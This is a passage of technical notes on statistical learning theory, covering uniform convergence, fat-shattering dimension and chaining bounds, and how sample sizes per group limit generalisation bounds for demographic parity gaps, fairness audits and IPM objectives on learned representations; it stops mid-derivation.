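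Smoothness can offset the effect of dimension on the rate of uniform convergence. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, use the fact that functions of $m$ variables with a bounded derivative of order $k$ have entropy exponent $p=m/k$. Uniform convergence at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ then requires $k>m/2$, so in ten dimensions $k$ must be at least six.

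Their own results concern the excess risk under squared loss, which is how much worse the learned predictor is than the best one in the class. It can shrink faster than the largest gap in the class. They divide the class into cells around a cover, fit a least-squares predictor in each cell and combine the results. The excess risk is of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ for $p<2$, so for $p=1$ it is $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For $p>2$ it is of order $n^{-1/p}$ in general, and $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ if the class contains the true regression function. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* also treats bounds based on the largest two-sided gap as the slow-rate approach, and gets fast rates by keeping a negative excess-risk term in the calculation.

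### Binary classes that no method can rescue

If the VC dimension is infinite, no uniform convergence bound can hold for every distribution $D$. For example, the class $\operatorname{sign}(\sin(\omega x))$ has infinite VC dimension because it shatters the points $10^{-1},10^{-2},\dots,10^{-N}$ for every $N$.

Let $N$ be a million, let the population be uniform on these points, and let every true label be $+1$. A sample of 10,000 contains at most 1% of the points. Because the class shatters all of them, some $\omega$ classifies every sampled point correctly and every other point incorrectly. This $\omega$ has empirical risk 0 and risk at least 0.99. A larger $N$ gives the same result for a larger sample.

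Uniform convergence also fails for this class on less artificial populations. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, then with probability 1 the sample points are linearly independent over the rationals. By a theorem of Kronecker, there are then arbitrarily large values of $\omega$ for which the classifier outputs $+1$ on the whole sample. For large $\omega$ the sine oscillates so fast that the classifier outputs $+1$ on only about half of the interval. The share of positive outputs is therefore 1 in the sample and close to $1/2$ in the population, however large $n$ is.

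These failures require values of $\omega$ with unlimited precision. Shattering a million points takes an $\omega$ with about a million digits. If a computer stores $\omega$ in 64 bits, the class has at most $2^{64}$ members, and the finite-class bound is 0.049 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Convergence can also still occur for particular populations when the VC dimension is infinite. On a population of ten points, any class of classifiers produces at most 1,024 labellings, so the finite-class bound applies.

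### The fat-shattering dimension

For real-valued functions, the condition depends on the accuracy required. Fix a scale $\gamma>0$. A class $\mathcal F$ shatters the points $x_1,\dots,x_d$ at scale $\gamma$ if there are thresholds $r_1,\dots,r_d$ such that, for each of the $2^d$ ways to label the points high or low, some $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$f(x_i)\ge r_i+\frac\gamma2\ \text{ at the high points},\qquad f(x_i)\le r_i-\frac\gamma2\ \text{ at the low points}.$$

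The thresholds are the same for all labellings, but $f$ may depend on the labelling. The fat-shattering dimension $\operatorname{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$ is the largest number of points that $\mathcal F$ shatters at scale $\gamma$, or infinity if there is no largest. For functions with values 0 and 1 and $\gamma\le1$, it equals the VC dimension. Some papers require a distance of $\gamma$ on each side of the threshold, which changes the scale by a factor of 2.

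For the Lipschitz functions above, points at least $\gamma$ apart can be shattered with all thresholds at $1/2$. Two points closer than $\gamma$ cannot be shattered, because a 1-Lipschitz function cannot change enough between them. The dimension is therefore exactly $(\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor+1)^m$ for $\gamma\le1$. At $\gamma=0.1$, this is 11 for $m=1$ and about 26 billion for $m=10$. The dimension is finite at every scale but grows without limit as $\gamma$ shrinks.

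The dimension also limits how small the Rademacher complexity can be. If $\mathcal F$ shatters $d$ points at scale $\gamma$, use those points as the sample. For any signs, the function that is high where the sign is $+1$ and low where it is $-1$ satisfies

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_if(x_i)\ge\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_ir_i+\frac\gamma2.$$

The term with the thresholds has mean 0, so the complexity on this sample is at least $\gamma/2$. Linear functions with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|x\|\le R$ have complexity at most $BR/\sqrt d$ on $d$ points, so their fat-shattering dimension is at most $(2BR/\gamma)^2$. For $B=R=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is 400 regardless of the number of features. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* extends the argument to samples larger than the shattered set by repeating its points.

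If $\operatorname{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$ is infinite, no sample size guarantees a gap below $\gamma$. Suppose the population is uniform on a shattered set much larger than the sample. Some function in the class is above the shattering thresholds on the sample and below them elsewhere, by the required margin, and another does the reverse. If the thresholds at the sampled points are on average at least as high as those at the other points, the first function has a gap of at least about $\gamma$. Otherwise the second does.

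A class satisfies $\gamma$-uniform convergence if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, large enough samples bring all gaps below $\gamma+\varepsilon$ with high probability for every $D$. Aiyer and colleagues proved that a bounded class has this property exactly when $\operatorname{fat}_{\gamma'}(\mathcal F)$ is finite for every $\gamma'>\gamma$. Ordinary uniform convergence therefore requires a finite dimension at every positive scale. The best result available in 1997 gave an error of at least $10\gamma$. Peter Bartlett and Philip Long then reduced the factor to any constant above 2.

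Their result also includes a counterpart to Sauer's lemma. Let $\gamma^*$ be the scale above which the dimension is finite, and let the distance between two functions be their largest difference on $n$ points. The entropy then grows in proportion to $n$ at scales below $\gamma^*/2$, at most like $\log^2 n$ above $\gamma^*/2$, and at most like $\log n$ above $2\gamma^*$.

### The optimal sample size at the optimal scale

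These conditions leave open how many examples are enough. In October 2026, Alon and colleagues settled the question in terms of the dimension at one scale. Let $\mathcal F$ have values in $[-1,1]$, let $0<\gamma<1$, and suppose that $d=\operatorname{fat}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$ is finite. For a universal constant $C$, every sample size

$$n\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every gap is at most $\gamma+\varepsilon$. This is the same order as for binary classes, with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension.

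Earlier results achieved either this sample size or this error, but not both. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, used chaining to obtain the optimal sample size, removing a factor of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ (about 21 for $\varepsilon=0.01$) from the older bounds. But their error was an unspecified constant multiple of $\gamma$, plus $\varepsilon$. Aiyer and colleagues reached $\gamma+\varepsilon$, but needed extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. The multiple of $\gamma$ matters when the dimension is infinite at finer scales, because more data cannot reduce that part of the error.

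Dudley's bound loses a factor of 4 here. The available covers have scales just above $\gamma/2$, so the leading term $4\alpha$ is $2\gamma$, and symmetrisation doubles it to $4\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.3$, the bound gives an error of 1.2 instead of 0.3. This happens because the scales now approach a positive limit $\alpha$ instead of 0. The triangle inequality allows links of length up to about $2\alpha$ at every level, so finer covers no longer guarantee short links.

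Alon and colleagues shorten the links by moving the representatives. Suppose $f$ lies within $R$ of its current representative $y$ and within $r<R$ of the next one, $x$. The functions that $x$ still has to represent lie in the intersection of two balls. A ball of the same radius $r$, with its centre at most $\sqrt{R^2-r^2}$ from $y$, also contains this intersection. For $R=0.51$ and $r=0.50$, the new link has length at most 0.10, while the triangle inequality allows 1.01. ChatGPT supplied this geometric lemma, and the researchers verified it. The resulting bound, for functions with values in $[-1,1]$, is

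$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\alpha+\frac{32}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N_2(\alpha+t^2)}\,dt.$$

The coefficient of $\alpha$ cannot be smaller than 1. If the class produces every pattern of values $\pm\alpha$ on the sample, the zero function covers it at scale $\alpha$, yet the class has complexity exactly $\alpha$. The second ingredient is a new covering bound, under which the entropy at scale $\gamma/2+u$ is at most a constant times $d\log^3(e/u)$, whatever the sample size. The integral is then of order $\sqrt d$. Symmetrisation with $\alpha=\gamma/2$ gives an error of $\gamma$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

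A matching example shows that neither part of the error can improve in general. It adds a small arbitrary function to a binary classifier $h$ with outputs $\pm1$:

$$f(t,x)=\Big(1-\frac\gamma2\Big)h(x)+\frac\gamma2\,b(t),$$

where $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $b$ is any function with values between $-1$ and 1. Choosing $b$ close to $-1$ at the sampled values of $t$ and close to 1 elsewhere creates a gap of almost $\gamma$ at every sample size. The classifier $h$ adds the usual binary gap.

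For a particular class, information about finer scales can still give a better bound. For the Lipschitz functions, $d$ is of order $\gamma^{-m}$, so the best choice of $\gamma$ in the theorem gives an error of order $n^{-1/(2+m)}$, which is only the rate that a single cover gives. Dudley's integral uses the entropy at all scales and gives $n^{-1/m}$ for $m\ge3$.

### Learning without uniform convergence

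For binary classification, a method can learn the class for every $D$ only if uniform convergence holds. Aiyer and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for real-valued predictions under absolute error: $\gamma$-uniform convergence holds exactly when some method can always come within $\gamma/2$ of the best predictor in the class, up to an error that vanishes with more data.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, showed that the equivalence fails for more general losses. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the parameter $w$ is a vector of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Each data point is an infinite sequence of fair coin flips $a_1,a_2,\dots$ with values 0 and 1, and the loss is $\sum_ia_iw_i^2$. The risk is $\|w\|^2/2$, so $w=0$ minimises it.

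With probability 1, some coordinate has the value 0 in all $n$ examples. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere has empirical risk 0 and risk $1/2$, so uniform convergence fails at every sample size, and empirical risk minimisation may return this vector. But if we add a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the empirical risk, the only minimiser is $w=0$.

Penalties of this kind work for a wide range of convex problems. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* considers nonnegative convex losses whose gradient is $H$-Lipschitz in $w$. With a suitable $\lambda$, the expected excess risk is at most

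$$\frac{256HB^2}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{2048HB^2L^*}{n}},$$

where $B^2$ limits the penalty function at the comparison vector and $L^*$ limits its risk. The number of coordinates does not appear. The proof relies on stability: replacing one example moves the penalised minimiser only slightly, so its loss on a training example is close to its loss on a new one.

Even when uniform convergence holds, an argument that doesn't rely on it may give a better bound. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) bounds the risk for real-valued classes using a dimension that requires all shattered points to share one threshold. Under a mild regularity condition, this bound is at most a constant factor worse than a standard uniform convergence bound based on the fat-shattering dimension.

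A stability bound holds only for the output of the method it was derived for. If a credit bureau compares many encoders and picks one by a procedure that nobody has analysed, it needs a bound that holds for all of them at once.

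## Demographic parity gaps of classifiers: what carries over and what group sizes add

In this section, $H$ is a class of classifiers, where $h(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually a yes-or-no decision to approve applicant $x$. Applying the finite-class bound once in each group gives a bound on demographic parity gaps that holds for all classifiers in $H$ at once. $H$ can be a class of encoders followed by one fixed head, but the largest gap over all heads needs a separate argument.

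### The finite-class bound in each group

Write $\mu_s(h)=\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid S=s]$ for the approval rate of group $s$ in the population, and $\hat\mu_s(h)$ for its approval rate among the $n_s$ members of the group in the sample. The parity gap is $\Delta(h)=|\mu_0(h)-\mu_1(h)|$, and $\hat\Delta(h)$ is the same difference on the sample. Each of the two rates is an ordinary average with one term per person. By the triangle inequality,

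$$|\hat\Delta(h)-\Delta(h)|\le|\hat\mu_0(h)-\mu_0(h)|+|\hat\mu_1(h)-\mu_1(h)|.$$

Suppose we know which group each person in the sample belongs to and nothing else. The records of the $n_s$ members of group $s$ are then independent draws from the distribution of $X$ given $S=s$, so the finite-class bound applies to them with $n_s$ in place of $n$. If each group gets a failure probability of $\delta/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h\in H$ satisfies

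$$|\hat\Delta(h)-\Delta(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|H|/\delta)}{2n_0}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|H|/\delta)}{2n_1}}.$$

The bound still grows with the square root of $\log|H|$, but it depends on the size of each group instead of the total sample size. Take a million classifiers, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 are older applicants and 500 are younger ones. The older group contributes 0.031 and the younger group 0.135, which gives a bound of about 0.17. A classifier with a sample gap of zero could therefore have approval rates about 17 percentage points apart in the population. For the same classifiers and people, the bound on the risk is 0.03.

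How much additional data lowers the bound depends on which group it comes from. Adding 1,500 younger applicants lowers the bound from 0.166 to 0.098, while adding 1,500 older applicants lowers it only to 0.164.

The sum of two bounds is slightly wasteful, because it allows for both rates being far off in the worst direction at once. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, use a version of Hoeffding's inequality for the difference of two averages. It also follows from McDiarmid's inequality: replacing one member of group $s$ changes $\hat\mu_0(h)-\hat\mu_1(h)$ by at most $1/n_s$, so the squared changes add up to $1/n_0+1/n_1$. With the union bound over $H$, this gives

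$$|\hat\Delta(h)-\Delta(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{2}\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big)}.$$

If a share $p$ of the sample belongs to the smaller group, the right-hand side equals the finite-class bound for the risk multiplied by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 for equal groups and 4.6 when $p$ is 5%. The table gives both bounds for 10,000 people, and the direct bound for a single classifier fixed in advance.

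| Members of the smaller group | Sum of two bounds, a million classifiers | Direct bound, a million classifiers | Direct bound, one fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| 2,000 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| 500 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.297 | 0.136 |

The last column shows the uncertainty that remains even when the classifier is fixed in advance. An approval rate near 50%, measured on 500 people, has a standard error of 0.022, and changing the hypothesis class can't reduce it.

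### Infinite classes

For an infinite class, we can replace $\log|H|$ as before. If $N(\alpha)$ functions cover the predictions of $H$ in the sup-norm, the one-scale bound in each group gives

$$|\hat\Delta(h)-\Delta(h)|\le4\alpha+\sum_{s}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4N(\alpha)/\delta)}{2n_s}}.$$

With Rademacher complexity the bound is

$$|\hat\Delta(h)-\Delta(h)|\le\sum_s\Big[2R_{n_s}(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_s}}\Big],$$

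where $R_{n_s}(H)$ is the complexity of the predictions on $n_s$ draws from group $s$.

A sup-norm cover works for both groups because it compares functions at every possible input. A cover that measures average differences over the whole population can fail for a small group. Two classifiers that disagree on 4% of the population can disagree on 80% of a group that makes up 5% of it, so one approximates the other poorly on that group.

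In the earlier example of a lender who forecasts repayment from 100 features with a million loans, the Rademacher bound on the risk was 0.021. If 5% of the loans went to younger applicants, the Rademacher bound on the gap between the groups' average forecasts is 0.118, and the covering bound at scale 0.001 is 0.127. For yes-or-no linear classifiers with ten features and a threshold, counting labellings gave a risk bound of 0.14 at $n=10{,}000$. With groups of 9,500 and 500, the corresponding parity bound is 0.68, which is close to useless.

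Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, prove a bound of the same type for group error rates. They train models to make the largest group error as small as possible. For a class of VC dimension $v$, the error rate in group $s$ is within order $\sqrt{(v\log n_s+\log(1/\delta))/n_s}$ of its population value, so the smallest group determines how well the sample measures the largest error. On a dataset of about 50,000 network connections, grouped by protocol, the largest group error was only 0.0007 higher on held-out data (0.0029) than in training (0.0022). However, the group with the largest error changed from TCP connections in training to ICMP connections on the held-out data.

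### Other conditional averages

Many fairness measures compare averages over fixed parts of the population. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treat them together as conditional moments,

$$\mu_j(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X,S,Y,h(X))\,\big|\,E_j\big],$$

where $g_j$ has values in $[0,1]$ and $E_j$ is an event that may involve $X$, $S$ and $Y$ but not $h$. For demographic parity, $g_j$ is simply $h(X)$ and the events are $S=0$ and $S=1$. Their concentration lemma concerns classifiers with outputs 0 and 1. If $n_j$ examples fall in $E_j$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h\in H$ satisfies

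$$|\hat\mu_j(h)-\mu_j(h)|\le2R_{n_j}(H)+\frac2{\sqrt{n_j}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n_j}}.$$

Here $R_{n_j}(H)$ is the largest complexity of $H$ on any sample of size $n_j$, so a single value applies to every event, whatever the distribution within it.

The proof starts as above: given which examples fall in $E_j$, those examples are independent draws from $D$ conditioned on $E_j$. This is where the proof needs the event not to depend on $h$. The next step relates the complexity of the functions $g_j$ to that of the classifiers. Since $h(x)$ is 0 or 1,

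$$g_j(x,s,y,h(x))=g_j(x,s,y,0)+h(x)\big[g_j(x,s,y,1)-g_j(x,s,y,0)\big].$$

The bracket lies between $-1$ and 1, so by the contraction lemma, multiplying by it cannot increase the complexity. The first term is the same for all $h$, and it adds $2/\sqrt{n_j}$ to the bound only because Agarwal and colleagues define complexity with an absolute value around the sum. Without the absolute value, a fixed function adds nothing, so the bound is smaller by $2/\sqrt{n_j}$, which is 0.089 for 500 examples. The lemma also holds for randomised classifiers, which draw $h$ from a distribution over $H$, because their moments are weighted averages of the moments of the individual classifiers.

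Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across groups among those who would repay, and separately among those who would not. Each event is now a combination of group and label, so two groups give four cells. Suppose 80% of the 9,500 older applicants and 60% of the 500 younger ones repay. The cells then contain 7,600 and 1,900 older applicants, and 300 and 200 younger ones. With a million classifiers and a failure probability of $\delta/4$ per cell, the sum of the two groups' bounds is 0.21 for the gap among those who repay and 0.29 for the gap among those who do not. The bounds grow mainly because the cells are smaller, since taking the union bound over more cells adds little. Dividing the groups further, for instance by both race and sex, shrinks the cells again.

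Agarwal and colleagues use the lemma to choose how strictly to enforce fairness during training. If training requires a sample gap of exactly zero, sampling error may exclude a classifier that is perfectly fair in the population. They therefore allow a sample gap of up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the concentration error. Apart from an optimisation error, the population gap of the trained classifier can then be up to $2\varepsilon$, because the sample gap can be $\varepsilon$ and the population gap can exceed it by another $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.166$, as in the first example, this guarantees only that the population gap is at most 0.33.

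Calibration does not fit this scheme because it conditions on the decision itself. It may require, for instance, that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group. The relevant part of the sample then changes with $h$, and for some $h$ it may be nearly empty. One can still bound the repayment share as a ratio of two averages, but this needs the further condition that each classifier in $H$ approves a reasonable share of every group.

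### Random group counts and rare groups

These bounds use the group counts in the actual sample and hold for any counts, so an analyst who already has the data does not need to know the groups' shares in the population. Planning a study does require those shares, because the counts are still random at that stage.

Let $p_s$ be the population share of group $s$. By a Chernoff bound, a tail bound for counts, the probability that $n_s$ is at most half its mean $np_s$ is at most $e^{-np_s/8}$. If $np_s\ge8\log(2/\delta)$, this probability is at most $\delta/2$, and Agarwal and colleagues can replace $n_s$ with $np_s/2$ in their lemma. For $\delta=0.05$, the condition requires an expected count of at least 30. If the expected count is 500, using 250 in the lemma makes the bound about 40% larger. Halving the count is very cautious here, because the same Chernoff bound shows that the count exceeds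 439 with probability at least 97.5%.

We cannot simply drop the condition on $np_s$. If a group makes up one in 10,000 of the population, a sample of 10,000 contains none of its members with probability 37%. The sample gap is then undefined, and the data are equally compatible with the classifier approving everyone in the group and approving no one. For any sample size, there are populations with rarer groups. So no bound on the parity gap can depend only on $n$, $\delta$ and $|H|$, as the finite-class bound on the risk does. To get a sample size that works for every population under consideration, we have to assume that all group shares exceed some fixed positive number.

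The same dependence appears in work on problems with more than two classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, assume that every group has positive probability. Apart from optimisation errors, their bound on unfairness is a sum over groups of terms of order $\sqrt{(d\log(en_s/d)+\log(m^2/\delta))/n_s}$, where $m$ is the number of classes and $d$ is an upper bound on the pseudo-dimension, which resembles the fat-shattering dimension but requires no margin around the thresholds. The bound has a further term because they compare each group with the population average, which weights the groups by their shares, and the method has to estimate those shares too.

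### Using the other groups' data

The bounds so far assume that only a small group's own data constrain the classifier. But a shared classifier also has to do well on the other groups, and their data may rule out most of $H$. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) uses this to derive a better bound on the small group's risk.

Their learner minimises a malfare function $M$, which combines the groups' risks into one number. It could be a weighted average, or the largest of the risks. Let $L_i(h)$ and $\hat L_i(h)$ be the risk and empirical risk in group $i$, for a loss in $[0,1]$. For group $i$, they define a restricted class $H_i^*$ that contains those $h$ that could still turn out to be the minimiser:

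$$M\big(\hat L_j(h)\text{ for }j\ne i,\;L_i(h)-\eta_i\big)\le\inf_{h'\in H}M\big(\hat L_j(h')\text{ for }j\ne i,\;L_i(h')+\varepsilon_i\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_i=\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n_i)}$ is the sampling error for one fixed function, and $\eta_i=2R_{n_i}(\ell\circ H)+\varepsilon_i$ is the error for the whole class. The left-hand side is an optimistic estimate of the malfare of $h$ on the sample, and the right-hand side a pessimistic estimate of the best malfare available. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, the trained model $\hat h$ lies in $H_i^*$ and satisfies

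$$|L_i(\hat h)-\hat L_i(\hat h)|\le2R_{n_i}(\ell\circ H_i^*)+\varepsilon_i.$$

The restricted class $H_i^*$ depends on the other groups' samples and on the population risk of group $i$. It must not depend on group $i$'s own sample, because the Rademacher bound requires a class fixed in advance. Since the population risk is unknown, $H_i^*$ cannot be computed. Cousins and colleagues therefore use the data to construct a slightly larger class, with wider margins, that contains $H_i^*$ with high probability, and compute the complexity of that class instead.

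In a simulated regression problem with groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500, the restriction lowered the estimated complexity from 0.183 to 0.135 for the smallest group, from 0.075 to 0.046 for the middle group, and from 0.047 to 0.046 for the largest. The reduction for the largest group was small because the smaller groups' data added little to what its own sample already determined.

These results concern risks, but the argument also works for parity gaps. Once $\hat h$ lies in $H_i^*$, we can bound the error of group $i$'s approval rate by the complexity of $H_i^*$ instead of $H$, then add the two groups' bounds to bound the error of the gap. This applies only to a model that minimises malfare. The term $\varepsilon_i$ still depends on $n_i$ alone, so data from other groups can reduce the error from choosing among many classifiers, but not the sampling error of a single classifier's approval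 rate in group $i$.

### Auditing a parity gap

Ajarra and Basu study, for finite and infinite classes, how an auditor can find a replacement for a model that the auditor cannot inspect. The auditor receives a sample of cases with the model's decisions, and the owner wants a replacement from a known class $\mathcal F$ with the same parity gap. A weak auditor has to find one model in $\mathcal F$ whose gap matches the audited model's, or comes as close as the class allows, up to an error $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$. A strong auditor has to find all matching models, so it returns a subset of $\mathcal F$ that must be correct and complete, each with probability at least $1-\delta$. The subset is correct if every model in it matches to within $\varepsilon$, and complete if it contains every model in $\mathcal F$ that does.

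For a finite class, weak auditing follows from uniform convergence. The auditor picks the model whose sample gap is closest to that of the audited model, and needs on the order of $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples from each group.

For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. It resembles the VC dimension, but counts labellings as the same if they give the same difference between the two groups' approval rates. For example, three points in the plane that linear classifiers can shatter, two from one group and one from the other, have eight labellings but only five possible differences: $-1$, $-1/2$, 0, $1/2$ and 1. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible differences on a set where the class produces all of them, here $\log_25\approx2.3$, compared with a VC dimension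 of 3.

They show that the SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, and that, up to logarithmic factors, a number of examples proportional to the SP dimension divided by $p(1-p)\varepsilon^2$ is sufficient for weak auditing. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough for weak auditing, as it is for learning. The factor $1/(p(1-p))$ is the square of the corresponding factor in the direct bound above. It equals 4 for equal groups and 21 when one group makes up 5% of the sample.

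Ajarra and Basu also state that no class of infinite VC dimension is auditable, even weakly, but an infinite VC dimension does not by itself rule out weak auditing. A similar statement is true for uniform convergence of the gap. If a class shatters a set of $2k$ points, at least $k$ of them belong to the same group, and the class shatters those too, so that group's approval rate on a sample can be far from its rate in the population. But weak auditing requires only one suitable model. Let $\mathcal F$ contain all yes-or-no functions, and suppose at least one feature has a continuous distribution. The auditor can estimate the audited gap, reject everyone in one group, and approve everyone in the other group who is below a threshold on that feature, chosen so that the approval rate equals the estimated gap. This uses only threshold functions, for which uniform convergence holds.

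They report that strong auditing is possible for every finite class but can fail for infinite ones, even those of small VC dimension. Their counterexample uses linear classifiers in the plane, which have VC dimension 3. All lines that pass through a certain region between the groups have the same parity gap, so infinitely many models match, and an auditor who checks them one at a time never finishes.

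The obstacle in this example is the requirement to return a complete list, not a shortage of data. With a large enough sample, the sample gaps of the audited model and all linear classifiers are within $\varepsilon/4$ of their population values. Instead of a list, the auditor can then return a rule that accepts any model whose sample gap is within $1.5\varepsilon$ of the audited model's. This rule accepts every model whose population gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the audited model's, and none whose population gap differs from it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

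Two separate tolerances are necessary, even for finite classes. With a single tolerance of 0.1, the auditor must include a model that is off by 0.0999 and exclude one that is off by 0.1001. Telling them apart takes on the order of 100 million examples, and models can be even closer to the limit, so no sample size is enough for every population. The proof for finite classes does not address this because it relies on counting errors on individual examples, which are defined for the risk but not for a parity gap.

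For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu propose estimating how common matching models are. The auditor draws models at random from $\mathcal F$ and reports the share whose sample gap matches. In a test on COMPAS with 1,000 labelled cases and a logistic regression as the audited model, the estimated parity gap was off by 0.023 and the estimated share of matching models by at most 0.005. That share depends on the distribution from which the auditor draws the models, and Ajarra and Basu describe the choice of distribution as largely arbitrary.

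## When a fairness objective on representations inherits the bound

The bounds above cover encoders followed by one fixed head. The credit bureau does not know which heads its lenders use, so it uses an integral probability metric (IPM), the largest difference between groups over many test functions. The same kind of bound applies to the sample IPM as to a parity gap if the encoders and test functions together form a simple enough class.

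### The IPM objective

Let $V$ be a discriminator class, a set of functions $v$ that turn a representation into a number in $[0,1]$. Write $\mu_s(v\circ h)=\mathbb{E}[v(h(X))\mid S=s]$ for the average in group $s$. The IPM objective is

$$D_V(h)=\sup_{v\in V}\big|\mu_0(v\circ h)-\mu_1(v\circ h)\big|,$$

and $\hat D_V(h)$ is the same quantity with sample averages. If $V$ contains just the two lenders' thresholds from the sample of 200 applicants, with gaps of 0.15 and 0, then $\hat D_V(h)=0.15$.

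Each composed function $v\circ h$ is itself a predictor, and $D_V(h)$ is the largest demographic parity gap among them, so no head in $V$ can have a parity gap above $D_V(h)$. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses an IPM for this reason. Earlier methods trained a network to predict the group from the representation, but it was unclear what the network's failure implied for later predictors.

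The discriminators are the sigmoid functions $v(z)=1/(1+e^{-(\theta\cdot z+b)})$ for all $\theta$ and $b$. A sigmoid is a weighted average of threshold functions with the same direction $\theta$ and different cutoffs, so it cannot separate the groups better than the best threshold. Any threshold can also be approximated by very steep sigmoids. The sigmoid objective is therefore the largest difference, over all hyperplanes (lines in two dimensions), between the shares of the two groups that lie on one side.

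Let $V\circ H$ be the class of all functions $v\circ h$ with $v\in V$ and $h\in H$. The objective inherits the bound for parity gaps of classifiers unchanged if a bound of the same form and rate, with $V\circ H$ in the complexity term, holds for $|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|$ simultaneously over all encoders $h\in H$.

### The transfer theorem

For every encoder $h\in H$,

$$|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|\le\sum_{s}\ \sup_{h'\in H,\,v\in V}\big|\hat\mu_s(v\circ h')-\mu_s(v\circ h')\big|.$$

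The right-hand side contains only ordinary uniform errors, one for each group. To prove the inequality, fix $h$ and write $a(v)$ for the signed group difference of $v\circ h$ on the sample and $b(v)$ for the one in the population. For every $v$,

$$|a(v)|\le|b(v)|+|a(v)-b(v)|\le D_V(h)+\sup_{v'\in V}|a(v')-b(v')|.$$

Taking the supremum over $v$ on the left gives $\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)\le\sup|a-b|$. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ gives the other direction, so $|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|\le\sup|a-b|$. By the triangle inequality, $|a(v)-b(v)|$ is at most the sum of the errors in the two groups, which completes the proof.

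With Rademacher complexity, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h\in H$,

$$|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|\le\sum_s\Big[2R_{n_s}(V\circ H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_s}}\Big].$$

*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) contains a bound of this form for a single encoder. For functions between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, its deviation terms are exactly three times as large because it uses empirical complexities, which an analyst can compute from the data.

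The fairness bound can have the same complexity term as the accuracy bound. Suppose the predictors are $g\circ h$ with $g$ in a class $G$ of heads, and the loss is $|y-g(h(x))|$ with labels 0 and 1. For predictions between 0 and 1, this loss equals $y+(1-2y)\,g(h(x))$, so the labels leave the complexity unchanged, as they did for thresholds under the zero-one loss. If $V=G$, both bounds therefore use the complexity of the same class, although the fairness bound uses it on samples of size $n_0$ and $n_1$. The fairness term is no larger if $V$ is a subset of $G$, but it can be larger if $V$ contains functions that no lender would use as a head.

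For finite classes, the composed class has at most $|V||H|$ members, and the bound becomes

$$|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|\le\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|V||H|/\delta)}{2n_s}}.$$

Suppose the bureau chooses among a thousand encoders and tests each with a thousand discriminators on 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants. This gives at most a million composed functions, so at $\delta=0.05$ the bound is 0.166, the same as for the million classifiers above. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference of averages lowers the bound to 0.136.

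### Covers of composed classes

For infinite classes, we can combine a cover of the discriminators with a cover of the encoders. Measure the distance between two encoders by the largest distance between their outputs, $\sup_x\|h(x)-h'(x)\|$, and suppose every $v\in V$ is $L$-Lipschitz. Write $N(V,\alpha_1)$ and $N(H,\alpha_2)$ for the covering numbers of the two classes. Then

$$N(V\circ H,\ \alpha_1+L\alpha_2)\le N(V,\alpha_1)\,N(H,\alpha_2).$$

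For the proof, take $v'$ within $\alpha_1$ of $v$ and $h'$ within $\alpha_2$ of $h$. For every $x$,

$$|v(h(x))-v'(h'(x))|\le|v(h(x))-v(h'(x))|+|v(h'(x))-v'(h'(x))|\le L\alpha_2+\alpha_1.$$

The first step moves the input of $v$, which is why $v$ must be Lipschitz. The second compares $v$ and $v'$ at the point $h'(x)$, so the representatives of the encoders must have outputs in the region where the discriminators are defined and covered. The one-scale bound in each group now gives

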